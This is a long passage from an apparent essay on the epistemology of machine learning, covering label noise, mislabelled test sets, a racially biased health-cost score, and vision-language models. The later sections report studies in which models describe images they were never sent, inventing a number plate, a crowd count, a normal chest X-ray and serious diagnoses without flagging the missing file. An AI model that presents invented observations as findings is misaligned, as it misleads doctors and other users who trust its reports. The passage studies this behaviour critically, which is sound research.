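The networks in the table had no dropout or similar safeguard against memorising, but adding safeguards made little difference. With dropout and a penalty on large weights, the ImageNet network still reproduced 91% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples, where d is the number of values describing each example. For their CIFAR-10 pictures, that is about 102,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network in the table had over 1.6 million.

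A picture of a ship is as likely to be randomly labeled "frog" as a picture of a frog is, so a random label is no evidence of what a picture shows. When a network trained on such labels returns "frog" for a new picture, the picture is about as likely to show a frog as it was before. The output still depends on the picture, since a different picture might get a different label, but nothing it depends on supports it. This is true even of the training pictures. The network's perfect score on them measures agreement with the assigned labels, and only about one in ten of those labels names what the picture shows.

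The experiment shows that a network can match 50,000 labels without finding a real pattern in them. A good fit is evidence of a pattern only if the learner would have struggled to fit labels without one. The theorem that justifies minimising mistakes on the training sample relies on the same idea, so it requires a simple set of candidate rules. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the sets of rules available to modern networks are so rich that the theorem's guarantee becomes empty.

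Yet networks that fit true labels perfectly often do well on new data too. A popular explanation is that training favours the simplest of the many networks that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual network, as opposed to that of a set of candidates, to success on new cases. They think the word "simplicity" makes the explanation seem better supported than it is without such a theorem. Zhang and colleagues give an example that supports this doubt. One proposed measure of simplicity is the overall size of a model's weights, with smaller weights counting as simpler. When the team preprocessed images of handwritten digits for a simpler kind of model than a neural network, this measure rose from 220 to 390, but the model made half as many errors.

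*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. This can speed up training on another task afterwards, or hinder it if the later layers have become too specialised. As with the birds, a network can have a useful representation and still give unsupported outputs.

### When wrong labels change the verdict

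Real labels are rarely random, but some are wrong. Suppose that patients with a certain test result have a 70% chance of being ill. Let a be the share of ill patients whom the data record as healthy, and b the share of healthy patients whom the data record as ill. If p is the true chance of illness, a model that learns the frequencies in its data will arrive at

$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

| Errors in the labels | Learned chance of illness | Verdict at a 50% cut-off |
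|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Ill |
| 20% of all labels flipped at random | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% | Ill |
| 40% of ill patients recorded as healthy, no errors among the healthy | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | Healthy |

Random flips pull every probability towards 50%, but they don't push any probability past it as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. One-sided errors can push a probability past 50%, and in the last row they make the verdict wrong for every group of patients whose true chance of illness is between 50% and 83%. The direction of the errors matters more than their number. In the last row, 28% of the labels are wrong, but if the same number of errors had fallen at random, the learned chance would be 59% and the verdict would still be correct.

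Anyone who knows a and b can recover the true chance:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

With q = 0.42, a = 0.4 and b = 0, this gives 0.7 again. The formula needs both error rates, not just the overall share of wrong labels, and they can't be worked out from the data. If 42% of the labels are "ill", the true chance may be 70% with many missed cases, or 42% with no errors. Somebody has to recheck a sample by a better method to estimate the rates.

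The rates must also apply to the patient in question. If the rates are the same for everyone, and a and b add up to less than 1, the errors don't change the order of patients, so a hospital that treats the 100 patients with the highest scores will still choose the right ones. If the rates differ between groups, the order can change. Suppose the records miss 40% of ill patients in one group and none in another. A patient from the first group with a 70% chance of illness will get a score of 42% and rank below a patient from the second group with a 50% chance.

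These calculations describe a model that learns label frequencies, but large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced varying shares of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. With half replaced, about 55% of frog pictures would still be labelled "frog" and only 5% would have any particular wrong label, so a model that learned the frequencies would still classify them as frogs. The networks fitted all the corrupted labels, and their errors on new pictures rose steadily as more labels were replaced. Memorising random errors can therefore make a network less accurate even when the correct label is still the most common.

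### Errors in the labels used for testing

Testers measure a model's reliability by comparing its outputs with labels that they take to be true. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. To avoid checking every label by hand, they first used a program to pick out labels that might be wrong. The program does this by using a network's predictions to estimate how often each true category gets each possible label. They assumed that mistakes depend only on the true category, so a tiger can be more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but a blurred image of a tiger is no more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than a sharp one.

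The program flagged the examples in which the network most strongly preferred another category to the given label. Five online workers then examined each flagged example, or only a sample of them for the two largest sets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which was the case for about half of the examples checked. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The figure was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet and 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches.

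Experts later spent over a minute on each of nearly 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They found fault with 16% of the labels that the program had not flagged, which suggests that the total share of faulty labels in ImageNet is closer to 20%. But more than half of the pictures whose labels they faulted fit two labels, and only about a fifth had one clearly better label.

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 labels in a test set are wrong. A model that classified every example correctly would score 94%, while a model that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100% even though only 94% of its outputs were true. Someone who used the score to measure reliability would choose the less reliable model.

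Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th when the labels were corrected, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The team estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if such pictures rose from about 3% to 9% of the test set. One explanation is that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, which the training and test sets share. The comparison may also favour ResNets, because the program used a ResNet-50 to find suspected label errors in ImageNet, and the corrected labels were ones that network had scored above the originals.

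One-sided errors in the labels distort a test more than scattered ones. In the group where the records miss 40% of ill patients, calling every patient healthy agrees with 58% of the labels but is correct for only 30% of the patients. A model that gives these patients a 42% chance of illness will look perfectly calibrated, although 70% of them are ill. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, note that measured error rates should carry over to future cases from the same distribution. But the error rates here count disagreements with the labels, so they don't show how often the model will be wrong about future patients.

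### The health score

A label can also mislead even when every record is accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems use commercial programs to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. The program the team examined used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems treated this score as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

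The team obtained the scores from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, together with diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The patients included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

If the score measured illness equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. In symbols, with H for health, R for the score, and B and W for the two groups,

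$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, B] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, W]$$

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker than White patients to qualify.

The gap arises because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the average difference as $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions. If each further condition added $1,800 to a patient's yearly cost, a Black patient with 4.8 conditions would cost exactly as much as a White patient with 3.8. (The real relationship is surely less tidy, especially among the most expensive patients.)

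*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the difference in spending to unequal access, which makes White people more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities. The researchers told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that income may contribute, since it is correlated with race. The hospital's data fit this account. Black patients had more chronic conditions and almost twice as many emergency visits as White patients, but fewer outpatient visits. Their average cost was still higher, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were so much sicker, so comparing only average costs would not have revealed the problem.

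As a prediction of cost, the score was about equally well calibrated for both groups, so the model did what its developers had trained it to do. The inputs supported the output "this patient will be expensive", but hospitals read it as "this patient is very ill", and the same inputs and score indicated different levels of illness in the two groups. A reliabilist has to say whether the process is supposed to produce true beliefs about cost or about illness. An evidentialist would ask what the doctor knew. A doctor who knew that the score predicted cost, and that her hospital spent less on equally ill Black patients, had good reason to revise the score upwards for them, but a doctor who saw only a "risk score" did not.

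### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that completely removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label might not remove all of it. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, their study illustrates how predicting a more direct measure of medical need instead of spending can improve both accuracy and equity.

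An audit that checks only the average error can miss the problem, even if it measures illness rather than cost. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used public synthetic data from the original study to convert the cost-based score into a prediction of illness, and found no detectable average error. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict illness, and used it to divide the patients into "pockets" of similar cases. Two patients counted as similar if many of the trees sorted them into the same final group. When they measured the average error in each pocket on separate data, they found that the score predicted too little illness in the sickest pockets, which held a third of the records, and too much elsewhere, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

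Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within that third. Modenesi and colleagues stress that these are separate problems. Raising the predictions for all very sick patients would help with the over-representation but would not change the gap between equally sick patients.

Developers can compare possible labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested a method for this on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, and concluded that even a sample of this size is enough to identify the label that minimises bias. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the bias from using cost as the label, since the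 classifiers predicted costs equally well for both groups.

Health labels can also be wrong. A list of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. The 26.3% difference could therefore be an underestimate. Laboratory results are less prone to this distortion, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

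### Support from neighbouring training examples

An audit by pockets shows where a model tends to go wrong, but a user may want to know whether to accept a particular output. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, propose "epistemic classifiers" for this purpose. They treat a network's output as a belief, and the training examples most similar to the input as its evidence. The procedure is:

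1. The network classifies the input.
2. In each of a few chosen layers, the program finds all training examples whose internal numbers lie within a set distance of the input's. The raw input can count as one of the layers.
3. It collects the labels of these neighbours.
4. It reports "I know" if every neighbour in every chosen layer has the same label as the output. If some neighbours have that label and others don't, it reports "I may know". If any layer has no neighbours, or no neighbour has the output's label, it reports "I don't know".

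Virani and colleagues call the labels found in a layer the "support" for the output. This support need not make the output more likely to be true, since neighbours can share a false label. The researchers start from the classical theory that knowledge is justified true belief, but drop the requirement of truth because nobody can check it when the network is in use. "I know" therefore means at most "I am justified".

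If the set distance is very small, no input has neighbours and the program always reports "I don't know". If it is very large, every input has neighbours of all kinds and the program always reports "I may know". The team chooses the distance that produces the most reports of "I know". The program could instead always take a fixed number of nearest examples, but then even a meaningless input would have neighbours.

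On MNIST, the network alone was right 96.0% of the time. With the set distance, the epistemic classifier reported "I know" for 59% of the digits. The network was right about 99.7% of those and 90.7% of the rest. Accepting outputs above a certain confidence did at least as well on these ordinary images, letting through 62% of the digits with 99.8% accuracy. The epistemic classifier did better when the team altered images to fool the network. It accepted none of them, whereas the confidence rule accepted 85% and was right about fewer than 3% of those. With traffic signs, however, the epistemic classifier accepted 14% of the altered images and was almost always wrong about them.

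The proposal is close to evidentialism, with the training data counted as the model's evidence. This raises the question of what happens when that evidence is false.

Random labelling mistakes make the program too cautious. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and an input has 20 neighbours that all really belong to its category. The chance that all 20 have the right label is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the program reports "I may know" even if the network is right and the case is clear. The developer could require 90% agreement instead of unanimity, but this would let through more cases in which the categories really overlap.

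The test should also catch most outputs of a network trained on random labels, provided that one of the chosen layers is close to the input, where similar pictures would have unrelated labels. With ten categories and ten neighbours, the chance that all ten labels agree is one in a billion. A test that used only layers near the output could fail, because training pulls pictures with the same assigned label together in those layers. A new picture's neighbours might all be labelled "frog" only because the network has memorised them as a group. Virani and colleagues also recommend combining early and late layers, but their reason is that it makes the classifier harder to fool.

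The test fails when the labelling mistakes are systematic. If the doctors who labelled a set of X-rays recorded every mild case of a disease as healthy, the neighbours of a new mild case will all have the label "healthy". The network will have learned to return "healthy" too, and the program will report "I know". The neighbours' agreement adds no support because their labels share a source, like the second copy of a newspaper that someone in Wittgenstein's example buys to check a story in the first. An evidentialist could still call the output justified, since it fits the evidence the model has, but a reliabilist would not, because the process is always wrong for mild cases.

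One-sided errors that affect only some cases are less dangerous. In the group where 42% of the labels are "ill", ten neighbours would all be labelled "healthy" in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, so the program would nearly always report "I may know". The doctor would learn from this that something is unclear, but not that the labels are biased towards "healthy".

The program could also help developers find mistakes if they ran it on the training examples, leaving each one out of its own neighbourhood. A frog labelled "truck" among dozens of correctly labelled frogs would stand out, but the mild cases labelled "healthy" would not. The program that Northcutt and colleagues used would also miss mistakes like these, because a network that has learned the labellers' mistake predicts the same wrong labels.

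The test would not have exposed the problem with the health score either. If we turn the score into a classifier that separates high-cost from low-cost patients, a very ill Black patient whose hospital spent little on her may have neighbours with similar insurance claims who all cost little too. The program would correctly report that it knows she is a low-cost patient. To find out that she needs help, someone has to compare the labels with a measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

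## Vision-language models that answer without the image

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so either input could support its answer. If the question alone makes an answer likely, the model can be right without using the image. As Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Goyal and others showed in 2017 that models trained on VQA v1, an early collection of questions about pictures, often answered correctly from the question text alone. The next version, VQA v2, paired similar images that give different answers to the same question, so a model that ignores the images can be right about only one of each pair. In 2018, Agrawal and others built test sets in which the usual answers differed from those in training, and found that models still relied heavily on the usual answers from training. Most later benchmarks nevertheless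 ask a single fixed question about each image.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In the 2026 study *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues tested how leading models respond when asked about an image they haven't been given. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions across 20 categories. One question is "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent each question as plain text, without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

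Asadi and colleagues asked vision-language models about images they had not supplied, and the models answered as if they could see them. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report describing a normal chest X-ray. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon, each citing supposedly visible details. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and found that the invented diagnoses tended towards serious disease.

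The rate depends on the prompt's wording. It rose in almost every model when the prompt said to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the same models did through their APIs, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included "Number of attachments: 1". The diagnosis experiment used a similar line, which falsely told the model that an image was attached. Most Phantom-0 questions don't explicitly claim this, though all of them presuppose an image.

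### The mirage score and chance

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six existing benchmarks and computed a mirage score for each of four models:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

In every reported pairing of model and benchmark, the score was above 50%, meaning that the model's accuracy without images was more than half its accuracy with them.

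Some of the mirage score on a multiple-choice test comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them, and each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. But the model is 35 points above chance with images and 20 points above chance without them, so it keeps only 57% of its above-chance accuracy when the images are removed. On a yes/no test, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 67%, even though it kept none of its above-chance accuracy.

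The same correction applies to the counts Asadi and colleagues give for three models. MedXpertQA-MM has specialist medical questions with five options, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with four.

| | With images | Without | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
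| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

A good deal of the score without the image remains after the correction, though much less for Gemini 3 Pro than for the older Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro's 49% also falls just short of the general claim, as does its 47% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The published scores may come from separate runs.

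A model that declines to answer without an image gets no credit, so a low score can reflect honesty as well as dependence on images. But the prompts discouraged declining, and those for the multiple-choice medical and academic tests required the model to select exactly one answer. A model that picks an option under that instruction hasn't claimed to see anything, so these results are weaker evidence about invention than those from Phantom-0.

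### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's text reveals about its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models and the human radiologists.

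The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the test questions. It must have learned regularities in the questions and answer options. For instance, if the writers tended to describe real findings in more detail than invented ones, a model trained on 100,000 answers could use that difference. The result damages the benchmark's credibility, but because the radiologists had no such practice, it doesn't show that any model reads X-rays better than they do.

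### Guessing, and the B-Clean filter

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess, and in 23 of 30 categories on MMMU-Pro. They infer that the model works in two ways and uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as though an image were there. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Either way, this check will miss some questions that a model can answer from text.

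The B-Clean filter runs every model under comparison without images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. It then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

| Accuracy with images, before and after filtering | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
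| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the rankings on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. They ended about five questions apart on one benchmark and ten on the other, which is too close to say which model is better.

Chance also inflates the number of questions removed. Three programs guessing independently would remove 58% of the questions on a four-option test (1 − 0.75³) and 49% on a five-option test. The real models removed about 75% of the questions on both tests.

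The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions from either the text or the image, another 10 only from the image, and the other 40 not at all. It scores 60% with images. The filter removes the 50, and the model then scores 20% (10 of 50), even though it can answer 60 of the original 100 from the image. The filter also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models rarely choose it, and questions whose wording points to the wrong option. Either could explain how GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

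### Results on later models

Later studies have found similar behaviour in newer models, though none has repeated *MIRAGE* exactly. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right image, a wrong one or a black one. The models wrongly answered in 57% to 75% of all cases. Only three quarters of the cases had an unsuitable image, so the models answered 76% to 100% of the questions they should have declined. The team's detector, which compares the question with parts of the image, cut the rate to 7.5% of all cases. It checks whether the image is relevant to the question, but a model given a relevant image may still answer without using it.

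In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an overlapping team (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) put 4,751 questions, with and without images, to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The averages differ widely between kinds of question.

| | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Declined without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 3% |
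| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| Chest X-rays, other questions (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 49% |

The models declined to answer most often where the image mattered most, but this may not reflect good judgement. The pattern nearly disappears when multiple-choice and open-ended questions are considered separately, so the models may just be more willing to answer when they have options to choose from. A limit on answer length cut some answers short, which may partly explain the low figures on the medical questions with images. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, so the study provides little information about that model.

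Ahmed and colleagues also applied the B-Clean rule. Without the image, at least one of the five models was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but five independent guessers would be expected to reach 70%. On open-ended questions other than yes/no, where guessing rarely works, the figure was 17.5%. The 17.5% is better evidence that text sometimes suffices, but it is far below the three quarters of questions that the rule removed in *MIRAGE*.

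Singla and colleagues wrote new questions to control how much the wording reveals. They took 540 images from 21 existing collections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions about each. It based three on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. All eleven models they tested did worst on the fourth type. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0% on those written from the image alone.

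Those questions might just be harder, so the team also ran six of the smaller open models without images. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, even on the original questions, which the same models answered correctly 40% to 69% of the time with images. The contrast with *MIRAGE* suggests that how well models can answer from text alone depends heavily on the questions. The team didn't run the commercial models without images, so those models' higher scores may reflect greater ability rather than less reliance on text. Human reviewers had to correct 43% of the automatically written answers to the fourth kind of question.

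### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the measure of error used in training. For question Q, image V and answer A, they prove that

$$L_{\text{best without image}} - L_{\text{best with image}} = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

The left side is the difference in average error between the best model that ignores images and the best model that uses them. The right side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always shows the correct answer. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average error of about 0.20, and a model that reads images perfectly has an error of 0. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the best model that ignores the image would have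 an average error of 0.69. When questions are predictable, using images reduces the error only slightly, so training does little to make a model use them, especially if the model has already learned a great deal from text.

Training data also seldom include questions with missing images, so the model doesn't learn to decline them. The team suggests that it then answers as though the most likely image were there. In an experiment that supports the point about training data, they trained a model further on valid images only, and the share of unsuitable images that it treated as evidence rose from 45% to 96%. When they added black images with instructions to decline, the share fell to zero for black images but remained above 90% for wrong images.

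Their full method trains models on black and wrong images as well as valid ones. Across ten models, it reduced the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. The true rates are probably lower, since people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's positive verdicts. The trained models also refused some valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of them in four training runs of one model.

### One failure or two

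A model that answers as though it had an image might represent something like the missing picture internally, or it might go straight from the words to the answer. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that both happen, and call the first failure "spurious images" and the second "textual biases". Removing wording that gives away the answer from benchmarks and training data would reduce textual biases but might not affect spurious images.

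They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in four steps:

1. They had each model answer a question with and without its image.
2. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two responses reached the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image said that it needed one.
3. They reworded questions slightly to obtain pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.
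4. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers while it processed the image and the response.

On the paired examples, the basic probes were right 57% to 75% of the time in the main set of tests, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. Probes that used the difference between the internal numbers with and without the image were right up to 97% of the time, but this is weaker evidence that they detect an imagined picture, because the team had defined the labels by comparing the same two runs. If two responses are nearly identical, their internal numbers will tend to be similar too, and the probe can detect that similarity without detecting an imagined picture.

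The evidence for two failures comes from differences between benchmarks. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. A model classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Relative to an empty question, the question text multiplied the probability that Ovis assigned to the correct answer by an average of about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and about 0.7 on VQA-RAD. The wording therefore gave little help on VQA-RAD, and the team infers that Ovis was relying on invented visual content instead.

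Other differences between the benchmarks could explain this, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that still needs causal tests. One such test would be to alter the suspected internal image and see whether the answer changes.

### What removing the image proves

Marcus drew sweeping conclusions from *MIRAGE* in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He took it to show that these models lack visual understanding, and inferred that jobs like architect and film editor are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues are more careful and say they don't claim that models never use images.

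If a model gives the right answer without the image, the text was enough, but the model may still use the image when it has one. A doctor who reads that a patient is 70, smokes and coughs blood may suspect lung cancer before she sees the X-ray. If she then sees a tumour, her answer stays the same, but she has still used the X-ray and would have changed her mind if it had shown no tumour. The labels in *Mirage Probes* would be the same for her and for a colleague who never looked at the X-ray, since both would give the same answer with and without it.

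Comparing a model's scores with and without images can show that its answers depend on the images more easily than it can rule this out. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them, so adding the images must have changed its answer on at least 28% of the questions, apart from random variation between runs. The true share could be much higher, because images may also have turned right answers into wrong ones, or one wrong answer into another. For questions the model got right both times, the comparison doesn't show whether the image had any influence. To find out, a tester has to change what the image shows instead of removing it.

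Removing the image can also change how the model works. Questions about missing images are rare in training, so a model's behaviour without an image may poorly predict how it behaves with a clear one. Still, the results show that a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model can read images. They also show that a model can fail to detect that the image is missing, which is dangerous in a hospital, where an upload may fail without anyone realising.

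### When the question alone supports the answer

A question alone can provide good support for an answer. If someone asks which side of the chest the heart is on in an X-ray, "the left" is correct for almost everyone, and a model could honestly give that answer without the image if it explained why. When the image is missing, the correct way to calculate an answer's probability is to average over the images that might accompany the question.

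However, this support depends on the population of questions. The text-only model's answers on ReXVQA were well supported among questions that the same people had written in the same way. A doctor who types her own question about a patient won't reproduce those writers' habits, so the habits don't support the answer she gets, just as the letters on the Covid-19 X-rays were useless at hospitals that used them differently. Even when her question does support the answer, the answer may add nothing to what she wrote, so treating it as a new finding would count the same evidence twice.

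Some further claims in a description of an unseen image may be safe, such as that a chest X-ray shows ribs. But the question "What is the license plate number shown?" gives almost no support to any particular number. In Phantom-0 there was no photograph for the answer to describe, and even if there had been, BYR 3342 would almost certainly have been wrong, because three letters and four digits allow about 176 million combinations. Each added detail makes the whole description less likely to be true, although it may make the description more convincing to the reader.

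The response also gives a false impression of where the answer came from. Suppose a witness in the Blue Bus case knew only the company's market share but testified that he had seen its bus. He would probably name the right company, but the court would treat a market share as an eyewitness report. A model that writes "no acute abnormality" because most X-rays of that kind are normal may also be right about the patient. But a doctor who reads this as a finding from the X-ray will give it far more weight than it deserves, and may see no reason to check whether the model received the file.

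## Vision-language models shown images that contradict their training

A tester can find out whether a model's answer depends on an image by changing what the image shows while keeping the question the same. Pictures of familiar things with one well-known fact altered, such as a chicken with three legs, are especially useful because the answer that training makes likely differs from the one the picture supports. The tester can then tell from the model's reply whether training or the picture had more influence.

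### An extra leg and an extra stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a test from seven kinds of picture. For the animal pictures, they asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known species, then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add a leg. They kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, showing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags, took pieces off chessboards and added rows to Sudoku grids. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

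Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures, then did far worse on the altered ones.

| Average of five models, altered pictures | Correct | Familiar but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
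| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

In the published averages, the models gave the correct answer 17.05% of the time and the familiar answer 75.7% of the time, but these figures include the original illusions, for which the familiar answer is correct. Without the original illusions, the averages are about 13% and 80%. GPT-5, which the team tested later, was correct 30.7% of the time with the original illusions included. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animals' legs only 5%.

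The pictures were not ambiguous. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the team invented the grids, so the models can't have learned the right numbers in training. The number of marks in each cell followed from its position, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested, so some of the errors came from an expectation based on the picture itself.

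Newer models do better but still show the same pattern. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears. Each question had four possible answers. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models picked the familiar number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. If they had miscounted and chosen among the three wrong answers at random, that figure would have been about 33%.

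Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, well below the open model Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%. A high score on normal pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting. The team ran these tests with reasoning switched off, and switching it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

### Failing to see the leg, or failing to use it

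A model shown five legs could answer "four" because it extracts too little from the picture to distinguish them from four. Or it could extract enough but give that evidence too little weight against its prior.

Vo and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal numbers from the model's image-processing part. The probe was right 95.3% of the time, and another probe, trained on the model's last layer, was right 89.1%. The model was right only 49.7% of the time, because it said "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

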